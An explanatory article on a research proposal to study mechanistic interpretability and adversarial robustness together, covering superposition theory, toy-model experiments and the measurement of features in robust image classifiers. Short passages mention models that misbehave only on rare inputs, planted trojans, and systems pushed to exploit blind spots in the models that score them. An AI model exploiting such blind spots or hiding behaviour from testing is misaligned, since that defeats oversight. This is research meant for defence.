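# Bereska's Proposal to Join Mechanistic Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness

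## What Bereska proposed and what it builds on

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* is a research proposal that Leonard Bereska, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, published in August 2024. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to work out what computation it performs. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone tampers with its inputs to fool it. Bereska argued for studying the two fields together, reasoning that whatever makes a network hard to understand may also make it easy to fool.

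Bereska made the proposal out of concern for safety, as AI systems were moving into energy, finance, healthcare and the military. Bereska observed that even the simplest kind of tampering, a tiny change to an image, still defeated the available defences, for reasons that were poorly understood. Bereska is the sole author of the text, which is self-published according to its citation note. Bereska's personal page lists the relationship between the two fields among several research interests, including how language models represent truth.

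### The terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong although a person would see no relevant difference. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Researchers measure it with a norm, which is a rule for the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm the size is the largest change to any single pixel, and a typical budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. If x is the input, y its correct label and L the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), the attacker wants the change δ that solves:

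maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Solving this exactly is intractable in general, so attackers approximate. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and brings the change back within the budget if it exceeds it. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under such an attack. It may overestimate the model's robustness, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed. In adversarial training, the developer applies the same attack to the training inputs at each step and trains the model on the attacked versions.

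The other terms describe the inside of a network. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one per neuron, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in that space. Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that this is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Superposition causes interference, the false signal that one feature produces in another because their directions overlap. A network can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains few of them, because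 two overlapping features then seldom appear together.

Superposition makes a network hard to interpret because single neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is the set of features and connecting weights that carries out a particular behaviour. To check whether a suspected part of a circuit matters, researchers use activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace an internal activation with the one it had on another input, and see whether the behaviour changes.

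### The review and the four links

The proposal developed alongside a review by Bereska and Gavves, which they first posted in April 2024 and revised that August. In section 8.1 of the revised version, on how mechanistic interpretability relates to neighbouring fields, they write of a "duality" between interpretability and robustness and cite "Bereska, 2024", which their reference list identifies as the proposal on Bereska's blog. They must have added the citation in the revision, since the proposal dates from August. The same passage describes interpretability-guided ways of finding and repairing adversarial weaknesses, which became one of the proposal's objectives in nearly the same words. Bereska and Gavves credit the idea to García-Carrasco and colleagues, who had traced an attack inside a language model.

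What the review covers in a paragraph, Bereska expands into four links:

- Methods that make a network more interpretable often make it more robust.
- Methods that make a network more robust often make it more interpretable.
- Interpretability tools help people design attacks, and an attack that works is evidence that the tool found something real.
- Adversarial examples help people interpret networks, for instance when they search for a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that a particular trigger sets off.

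Most of Bereska's list comes from an early 2023 forum post by Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher whose work Bereska and Gavves cite. Casper described four connections between interpretability and robustness. He grouped the ways each helps the other into one connection, which Bereska splits into two. Both lists include designing attacks and learning from them. Casper's remaining connection, which Bereska leaves off the list, was about deception. If a model behaves badly only on rare inputs that testing is unlikely to hit, then reading its internals and attacking its internals are two of the few ways to catch it. Casper also concluded that networks mostly rely on useful patterns that people cannot perceive, and that this is a problem for any interpretability that relies on human intuition. Bereska, by contrast, leaves the cause of adversarial examples open and hopes that interpretability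 will settle it.

The classic study of the first link, that interpretability aids robustness, is by Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez in 2017. They trained networks with a penalty on the input gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The networks became harder to fool, and their saliency maps, which show the pixels that matter most to a decision, became easier to read. For the second link, that robustness aids interpretability, Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarially trained image classifiers gave far more recognisable pictures when researchers visualised what their internal units respond to.

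Both results are correlations between two good properties, and a correlation does not show a shared cause. The gradient penalty shows how easily such a correlation can arise without either property causing the other. A small change δ to the input raises the loss by roughly δ multiplied by the gradient, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise it by at most about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Shrinking the gradient therefore weakens the attack. It also changes the saliency map directly, because a saliency map is often just a plot of that same gradient. The penalty affected both, so the result can be explained without supposing that readability made the network robust. Bereska concedes that the mechanisms behind these connections "remain poorly understood", which is the reason for the proposal.

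### Five explanations of adversarial examples

If interpretability is to explain why networks are easy to fool, it needs candidate explanations to test. Bereska reviews five.

The theory of **non-robust features** comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. It holds that images contain patterns that predict the right label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. A network trained only to be accurate will use these patterns, and an attacker can then overwrite them without visibly altering the picture. In support of the theory, networks trained on adversarially perturbed images, with labels that look wrong to a person, still did well on ordinary test images, so they must have learned something predictive from the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such patterns are useful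 in general, since those in the original datasets came from networks trained by one method, supervised learning.

The superposition explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores features. Because the features overlap, an attacker can add small amounts of many of them, and their interference adds up to a large false signal in a feature that matters. The theory predicts that networks with more superposition will be easier to attack.

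**Boundary tilting.** Real images occupy a thin sheet within the much larger space of possible pixel values. A decision boundary can correctly separate cats from dogs everywhere on that sheet but tilt so far that it lies just above the sheet, so a tiny step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Bereska takes this to suggest that vulnerability may be inherent in high-dimensional classification, since even simple linear classifiers are vulnerable in this way.

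**Insufficient regularization.** On this view, ordinary training applies too little regularization, which is any pressure during training towards simpler or smoother solutions. The success of adversarial training supports this view, although Bereska notes that the relation between standard regularization and robustness remains unclear.

The **neural tangent kernel** is a mathematical approximation of how a very wide network learns. Its eigenvalues rank patterns in the data by how fast the network learns them. The proposal is that adversarial examples exploit the patterns the network learns fastest, which may mean nothing to a person.

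Bereska points out that these explanations are compatible, and some clearly are, since a network could use brittle patterns and also store them on top of each other. But the non-robust features theory and the superposition theory predict different results for a network with so many neurons that no two features need to overlap. If interference is the main cause of adversarial examples, such a network should be much harder to fool. If the cause is brittle but predictive patterns in the data, the network will still use those patterns, and an attacker will still exploit them, even though they are stored separately. This difference matters a good deal for Bereska's programme, because separating a network's features would also protect it only in the first case.

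### Objectives and experiments

Bereska sets four objectives. The first is to investigate superposition's role in interpretability and robustness. The second is to develop ways to reverse-engineer robust models, going beyond locating where vulnerable models fail. The third is to create methods that use interpretability to find and mitigate weaknesses across architectures and tasks. The fourth is to design training methods that use adversarial robustness to make networks more interpretable.

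Bereska proposed four experiments, the first of which concerns superposition. Researchers would develop a numerical measure of how much superposition a network contains, then check whether it tracks robustness across architectures. They would also try to reduce superposition during training, for example with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values the network uses and so pushes many of them to zero. If robustness rose as superposition fell, that would be stronger evidence than any survey of existing networks, because the researchers would have changed the supposed cause. It still wouldn't be proof, since such a penalty also changes other things about a network. Bereska addressed how to measure superposition in a 2025 follow-up study.

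Another experiment would compare a standard model with an adversarially trained one on the same benchmark tasks. Researchers would apply circuit analysis to both, write out each model's decision process in symbolic form, and look for differences. This is the most ambitious item in the plan. Bereska and Gavves acknowledge that finding circuits by hand is laborious and quickly becomes infeasible as models grow, and that networks can reorganise to keep a capability after someone removes the component responsible for it (the "hydra effect"). A circuit diagram of a robust model might therefore omit the parts that make it robust.

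One of the remaining two experiments uses interpretability to improve defence. Researchers would find the brittle features or circuits that attacks exploit, change the architecture or training to address them, and test whether the model becomes more robust without becoming less interpretable. The other experiment uses attacks to test hypotheses about how a model works. For example, a researcher who believes that a certain circuit detects dog ears would design an attack aimed only at that circuit and predict what the model will do. A wrong prediction would refute the hypothesis.

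Bereska's plan is loose. It does not specify the datasets, architectures or attack budgets, or what size of correlation would count for or against the superposition theory. Bereska does, however, put understanding mechanisms ahead of improving scores on robustness and interpretability benchmarks.

The history of the field gives that rule some support. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defence proposals that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than first reported. The defences had looked good because they were tested against poor attacks. Unlike a benchmark score alone, knowing why a defence works would give a researcher some reason to expect it to survive the next attack.

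One risk Bereska lists is "interpretability illusions", convincing but wrong explanations that may create a false sense of security. The other risks are that interpretability research will help people build more sophisticated attacks, make AI systems more capable as a side effect, and let someone extract private information from a model. To address these risks, Bereska proposes ethical review, protocols for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly, and a preference for defensive over offensive work. That preference is slightly at odds with an experiment whose first step is to design new attack algorithms. Computer security has the same tension, because defenders must find vulnerabilities before they can fix them.

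### Are small perturbations a good testbed?

Bereska justifies the proposal largely by treating adversarial robustness as a testbed and a proxy for other safety problems. Few people worry that a photograph with altered pixels will cause a catastrophe, but Bereska argues that if researchers cannot defend against small, crafted perturbations, "we're unlikely to solve more complex safety issues."

The premise is sound. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) reviewed nearly a decade of defences and found modest progress. DiffPure, then one of the best defences without a mathematical guarantee, classified 74% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 43% once an attacker could make changes of size 4/255. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; conference proceedings 2026), a critique of research on attacking language models, calls robustness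 to small perturbations "largely unsolved to this day".

Adversarial weakness may also matter beyond images. Many plans for making AI safe train a main system against the judgement of a helper system, such as a model that scores its answers. FAR.AI's researchers argue that if the helper has exploitable blind spots, training will push the main system towards them. Even highly skilled systems can have such blind spots. The group trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games.

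The objection is that progress on small perturbations may not help against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. They then tested the best defence of the day for handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network that had withstood many attacks within its perturbation limit. When an attacker could change the background pixels as much as it liked while leaving the digit legible, the network failed every time. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within about six tries.

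A defence that solved the small problem rather well gave no protection against a neighbouring one, so rising robust accuracy is little evidence of safety in general. This seriously weakens the idea of a proxy, but it does less to undermine Bereska's literal claim that *failure* on the small problem is a bad sign for the large ones. Rando and colleagues argue nearly the same thing, that without progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, there is little hope of solving the vaguer ones that language models pose.

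Even that weaker claim is open to doubt, for a reason Rando and colleagues give themselves. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never label a cat that way, so what counts as an error depends on the input. A language model that must never explain how to build explosives seems to have a simpler task, because that answer is forbidden whatever the prompt. The large problem might therefore be easier than the small one. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that the large problem is hard for its own reasons, not that defending against small perturbations is a step towards solving it.

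The best defence of Bereska's position comes from the opposing paper. Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, had helped to introduce the small-perturbation problem in 2014 as a deliberately simple exercise, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that it had not. But Goodfellow added a partial dissent, arguing that work on small perturbations is worthwhile basic research when it shows how deep networks function and where they fall short. On that view, the value of the work depends on the mechanism it uncovers. Superposition is the most promising candidate in the proposal because it is a general fact about how networks store information and is not specific to images. If it turns out to cause adversarial examples, that finding could apply to other problems even though the defences did not.

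## Toy models in which superposition can be controlled

Bereska's first experiment needs a network in which researchers can increase or decrease superposition. That is hard in a large trained network, partly because nobody has a complete list of its features. In a toy model, a very small network trained on artificial data, researchers choose the features and can calculate exactly how much they overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the toy model that most later work has adapted.

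### How the model works

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The first number might stand for how much dog snout a picture contains, and the second for how much car door. The network must squeeze this list through a middle layer with only m dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

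x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the middle layer stores feature i. The transposed matrix Wᵀ reads the features back by measuring how far h points in each of those directions. The biases b are adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. For a single feature, the reconstruction is:

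x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is the interference, and it is zero only if Wᵢ is perpendicular to the direction of every other feature present in the input.

Two features and one dimension are enough to show why sparsity leads to superposition. Suppose each feature appears in one input out of 100, independently of the other. A network that stores only the first will get the second wrong whenever it appears, which is once in 100 inputs. The network can instead store the two in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. When the first feature appears alone, the reading for the second is negative, and ReLU turns it into the correct answer, zero. The network now fails only when both appear together, about once in 10,000 inputs. If both features were present in nearly every input, they would usually cancel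 each other and the arrangement would be useless. Without ReLU, storing more features than the network has dimensions never helps.

The degree of superposition is the number of features per dimension, which researchers can calculate from the weights because each learned feature has a length of about 1. As Elhage and colleagues made the data sparser, this number rose from one to two, stayed there over a wide range of sparsity while the features formed antipodal pairs, and then rose again as the features formed more crowded shapes such as pentagons.

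### How small nudges add up

On ordinary inputs, slightly negative biases cancel some of the interference by offsetting slightly positive false signals. An attacker can overwhelm the biases with many small changes whose interference all pushes the target in the same direction.

A worked example, which comes from none of the papers, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take 100 features of length 1, spread evenly over 20 dimensions, and ignore the bias and ReLU. If the attacker changes the input by δ, the target's reconstruction moves by the sum of every δⱼ multiplied by that feature's overlap with the target. With a total length of 1 to spend, the attacker does best by making each δⱼ proportional to the overlap. The shift is then the square root of the summed squares of the overlaps, and for an even spread that sum is 100/20:

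√(100/20) = √5 ≈ 2.24

Without superposition, the only overlap is the target's overlap with itself, so the largest possible shift is 1.

Most of the 2.24 comes from features unrelated to the target. The attacker directly raises the target by about 0.45 and changes each of the other 99 features by about 0.09. A typical overlap is 0.2, so each of those changes moves the target by 0.018, but together they move it by about 1.8. A change of the same length in a random direction would typically move the target by about 0.22, a tenth as much, because most of the effects would cancel. This would explain how a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

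Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on their trained models, allowing the attacker to change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They pointed out that more data might not help, because superposition is the best solution for sparse data even when the data are unlimited, so a perfectly trained network would still be vulnerable. But they hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since good theories already existed that didn't involve it.

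### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the question using a model of the same design, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 copies on data that ranged from dense, with every feature always present, to sparse, with each feature present a tenth of the time. They attacked each copy by adding a little noise and then taking one step along the gradient, with the same budget of 10% of the average input's length. They added the noise because a ReLU that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, which can hide a weakness from an attacker who relies on gradients.

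Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, though they suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. A likely reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so ReLU removes much of the disturbance. If so, the amount of superposition alone will be an imperfect guide to robustness in any network.

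The experiment has a confound, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge. They controlled superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, so the models with more superposition were also tested on sparser inputs. They argue that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero and give an attack fewer routes through the network.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs across the same range of sparsities. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. This comparison helps with the confound because it holds the original data fixed, but it introduces another possible confound. An attacked input has small values in many features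 at once, so it resembles denser data, which reduces superposition by itself.

The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. So adversarial training must have done something besides reducing superposition, perhaps rearranging the overlaps that remained. Elhage and colleagues had already found that adversarial training was a poor way to remove superposition altogether, since it disappeared only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

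In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes the network abandon its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to pack into the same space. This explanation makes the result less favourable to the superposition-vulnerability hypothesis. Elimadi first reproduced the fall in superposition at four sparsity levels, then built data with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 faint ones (values of at most 0.2). The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 faint features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

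The experiment's settings made this outcome likely. The attacker's budget was roughly 1, several times the largest value a faint feature can take, so storing a faint feature would have done little to help a network under attack. The four sparsity levels also came from the range in which adversarial training consistently removed extra features. The experiment still shows that superposition can fall as a by-product of discarding fragile features. A drop in superposition after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that superposition made the network fragile.

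### A task with an exact right answer

Both of those studies measured how badly a network rebuilt its input, whereas an adversarial example usually causes a wrong classification. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task. The network receives several groups of numbers, one group per class, and must identify the group with the largest sum. It has fewer hidden dimensions than classes, so the classes must overlap. After an attack, the researchers can add up the groups again to check whether the correct answer has changed. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not. With photographs, researchers usually have to assume that a small change does not alter the correct label.

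The network is linear. One matrix, Wₑ, compresses the input, and a second reads out a score for each class c using a direction w_c. To turn class j into class k, the attacker wants to raise the difference between their two scores. That difference changes by (w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ, which for a δ of fixed length is largest when δ points the same way as:

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In the trained networks, the direction that stored a class was nearly the same as the direction that read it out. The best attack therefore changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction and w_k − w_j. The attack changes only the numbers for j and k if the class directions are perpendicular, but also changes the numbers for other classes if they overlap.

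An example in the paper has three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 pointing along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 points halfway between them, its overlaps with the two cancel, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change class 3's inputs. If class 3 points along (1, −1) instead, the attack sharply lowers its inputs. The two networks have the same number of dimensions and classes, so the arrangement of the classes alone accounts for the difference.

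Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare this prediction with the attacks that PGD found. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. The results for 30 and 90 classes were the same when they added a ReLU to the output.

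The match confirms that the formula describes attacks on these networks, but it is not evidence that overlap makes the attacks succeed. In a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so a close match is expected. An independent replication in 2026 found that PGD matched the formula even when every class had its own dimension, although the attacks then failed. The result for an attack that only estimates gradients, by trying small changes, is somewhat more informative, since it still reached 0.86 and 0.79 in the two larger networks.

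Removing the overlap gives better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful adversarial example in 1,000 attempts when the model had as many dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily as more classes shared each dimension. The replication showed the same trend. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a perturbation budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 5 dimensions, replication |
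|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The difficulty of separating more classes cannot be the main explanation for the lower robust accuracy in the table. In the original, robust accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions. The gap was smaller but still large in the replication, at 97.3% against 50.4%.

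Some of the differences between the two sets of figures have known causes. The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and suggests that this made the two-dimensional ones more robust. It also found that the published code left out the five restarts of the PGD attack described in the paper, which makes the attack weaker. For ten classes in five dimensions, the figure is 97.0% with the released code, 87.2% in the paper, and 70.5% with the replication's stronger attack. The main trend still holds after this correction. A secondary claim, that extra dimensions add robustness even when the number of classes per dimension stays the same, is less well supported, since the replication found the opposite at two classes per dimension and no real difference at three.

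### Why an attack on one network fools another

An attack made for one network often works on another trained separately, and any theory of adversarial examples has to explain why. Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks transfer when two networks arrange their features in the same way. Rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference, because the best attack depends only on the overlaps between features, and rotation doesn't change them.

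They tested this by varying which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights learned unrelated arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With linked pairs of inputs, 33% transferred. In a third setup, the classes formed a ring, with neighbours often active together. This led every network to learn nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

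The replication again found that transfer rises with similarity, though its figures differed in the two correlated conditions. Stevinson and colleagues report that linked features become perpendicular, which keeps them from interfering, but in the replication this happened only when there was room. In a tight space, the linked features collapsed towards a single direction. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in their models.

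These results show that shared geometry is enough to make attacks transfer. They do not favour superposition over the theory of non-robust features, which also predicts transfer because two networks trained on the same data would learn the same brittle patterns.

### An image classifier with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this layer had two to ten dimensions. For each successful attack, they measured how far the altered pixels pushed towards each class other than the original and the one the network switched to. They compared this pattern with the overlaps in the last layer.

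The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. In one case, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The researchers found the same trend on three other image sets and in two other kinds of network. It also appeared without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps a network's weights small. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This fits poorly with the view that adversarial examples come from too little regularization, since more regularization here made the attacks depend more on interference.

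But interference in the last layer did not determine how often attacks succeeded. In an appendix to the paper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a budget of 2/255 was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, so the widest network lost a larger share of its correct answers under attack. Giving each class its own dimension made attacks impossible in the toy task, but on CIFAR-10 it left the network about as easy to fool as before.

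Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the weakness is not a general effect of reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not. Their argument seems right, but the figures are also a problem for the superposition-vulnerability hypothesis. The damage comes either from overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or from something else.

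Outside researchers have checked this half of the study less. Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* releases 80 vision transformers trained to replicate it. Their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are close to the originals, at 54.0% for the narrowest layer and 89.9% for the widest, but the release does not include results under attack.

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They base sufficiency on a toy task in which every number in the input is genuine evidence for its class, so the network has no brittle patterns to rely on. Attacks still succeed, but only when the classes overlap. Superposition is not necessary because a network may have several weaknesses, and an attacker will use whichever one requires the smallest change to the input. A toy model cannot show which weakness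 matters most in an ordinary image classifier, because the experimenter decides how sparse the features are and how much room they have, and can make interference as harmful as desired. Answering that question requires estimates of how much superposition ordinary networks contain and whether the robust ones contain less.

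## Measuring superposition in trained image classifiers

The features of a trained image classifier are unknown, so researchers have to estimate how crowded its layers are. The toy-model measure, which adds up the squared weights, does not work for these classifiers. In an ordinary ReLU network, doubling a layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the outputs unchanged. The measure would quadruple, even though the layer would be no more crowded.

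The first step of the first experiment in Bereska's proposal was to develop an indirect measure of superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) developed one. It uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate a layer's features, then calculates how widely the layer spreads its activity across them.

### Effective features

Call the layer's N activations x, the SAE's feature activations z, and its reconstruction of the layer x′. The SAE's training minimises:

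‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total activation, and λ sets its weight. Because activation is costly, the SAE uses a feature only as far as it improves the reconstruction. Bereska and colleagues therefore treat total activation as a budget and calculate each feature's share of it over many inputs:

pᵢ = total activation of feature i / total activation of all features

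They then take the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is higher when the shares are more even, and convert it into a count:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

F is the number of effective features, and F/N measures superposition. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat. A few individuals of a rare species therefore add little to the total.

Suppose three features have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.25 ln 4, or about 1.04, and F is about 2.83. If the layer has two neurons, its superposition is about 1.41. F would be 3 if the shares were equal, and about 1.12 if they were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

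Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, citing Shannon's theorem on how far a message can be compressed. This interpretation is too strong because interference depends on the angles between features, which the formula does not use. Three features need three perpendicular directions to avoid interference, whatever their shares. F can never exceed the number of features in use, so some features must overlap if F is greater than N, but they may also overlap when F is lower.

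The measure did well on toy models. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of them to represent 20 features with five neurons and calculated the superposition from each model's weights. The correlation between these values and the estimates from an SAE that used only the activations was 0.94. When they applied the squared-weight measure to the SAE's weights instead, they got values between 0.1 and 0.7, but the correct values were between 1 and 4. Every feature in these toy models is a separate direction, which may not be true of trained networks. Bereska and colleagues cite evidence that some networks represent concepts of time as circles.

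The count also depends on the SAE's settings. An SAE with a larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones. On a small logic task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, provided λ was at least 0.1. At 0.01 the count kept rising, and at 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. A different random start can also change the count for the same network. Bereska and colleagues therefore advise comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating F as a literal number of features.

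### What adversarial training did to the count

If interference makes networks easy to fool, training them to resist attacks (adversarial training) should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested whether adversarial training always reduces interference. They also tested the hypotheses that harder tasks shift the effect of this training towards fewer features and that larger networks shift it towards more.

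The researchers used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture. They also used ResNet-18, a deeper CNN with 18 layers. The pictures came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing, in the same format but harder to classify) and CIFAR-10, and the tasks had between two and ten classes. The researchers trained networks against PGD with budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where 1 is the full range of brightness. They then trained a separate SAE on each layer. For convolutional layers, they treated each position in the picture as a separate sample, so a filter that finds edges everywhere counts as one feature.

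Adversarial training did not always reduce the number of effective features. With two classes, the count rose to as much as twice that of the undefended network. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, most of all in early layers. The count fell more on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. For each case, the researchers fitted a straight line to the count against the training budget. Each step up in difficulty, from two classes to three, five and ten, lowered the slope by about 0.75, which at a budget of 0.3 is about 22% of the original count.

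The change in features also depended on the network's size. Networks with one hidden layer of eight neurons or filters lost features on every task, while the largest, with 512 neurons or 64 filters, gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep layers. This growth disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

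Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern with two regimes. In the **abundance regime**, an easy task leaves a large network with spare capacity, and it adds features that help it resist attacks. In the **scarcity regime**, a hard task already strains a small network's capacity, and it becomes robust by keeping fewer features. They give no formula for the balance between task and capacity, so their account can't be used to predict which regime a new network will fall into. Another possible explanation for the falls in the smallest networks is that a network with eight neurons fails to learn the task under strong attack, and a network that has learned little will have few features.

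The ResNet-18 trend calls for particular caution. The line relating width to feature growth fits very closely, but its test statistic has two degrees of freedom, so it rests on only four widths, from a quarter of the standard width to double. The researchers weighted each layer by its number of parameters to get one figure per network. About three quarters of ResNet-18's parameters are in its last stage, where features grew, so the figure reflects little of what happened in the early layers, where they shrank. The attack budgets are also unclear. On CIFAR-10 the attack took ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 20/255, or about 0.08, from its starting value. Unless the attack began from a random point, it could not have used all of a budget of 0.1 or more.

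Bereska and colleagues list several results they cannot explain:

- On three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the count and stronger training pushed it below the starting level. A straight line describes such a curve badly.
- The counts on clean and attacked images sometimes agreed and sometimes differed widely.
- Two-class MLPs occasionally had fewer features than three-class ones, against the predicted trend.
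- The first layer shrank most in MLPs and the second in CNNs.
- The statistical evidence was consistently stronger for CNNs than for comparable MLPs.

### Robust networks that are easier to reconstruct

Gorton and Lewis reached a different result on a harder task. They took ResNet-18s already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network had ordinary training, and the others had been trained against attacks of increasing size. They then trained SAEs on each network's four main stages, allowing each SAE only 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. At each limit, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

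They interpret the lower error as less superposition. A crowded layer has more features for the SAE to learn and more of them active at once, and the overlaps make it harder to tell which ones are present. They write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but it could be lower only because robust networks use fewer features per picture. If two networks each gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, neither would have any superposition. But if one had 60 features active on a typical picture and the other had 30, an SAE limited to 32 active features would reconstruct the second network better. This explanation fits Elimadi's suggestion that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features.

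Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked pictures. If an attack works by nudging many overlapping features, the count should rise. The table gives the average counts over 100,000 pictures per condition.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
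| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
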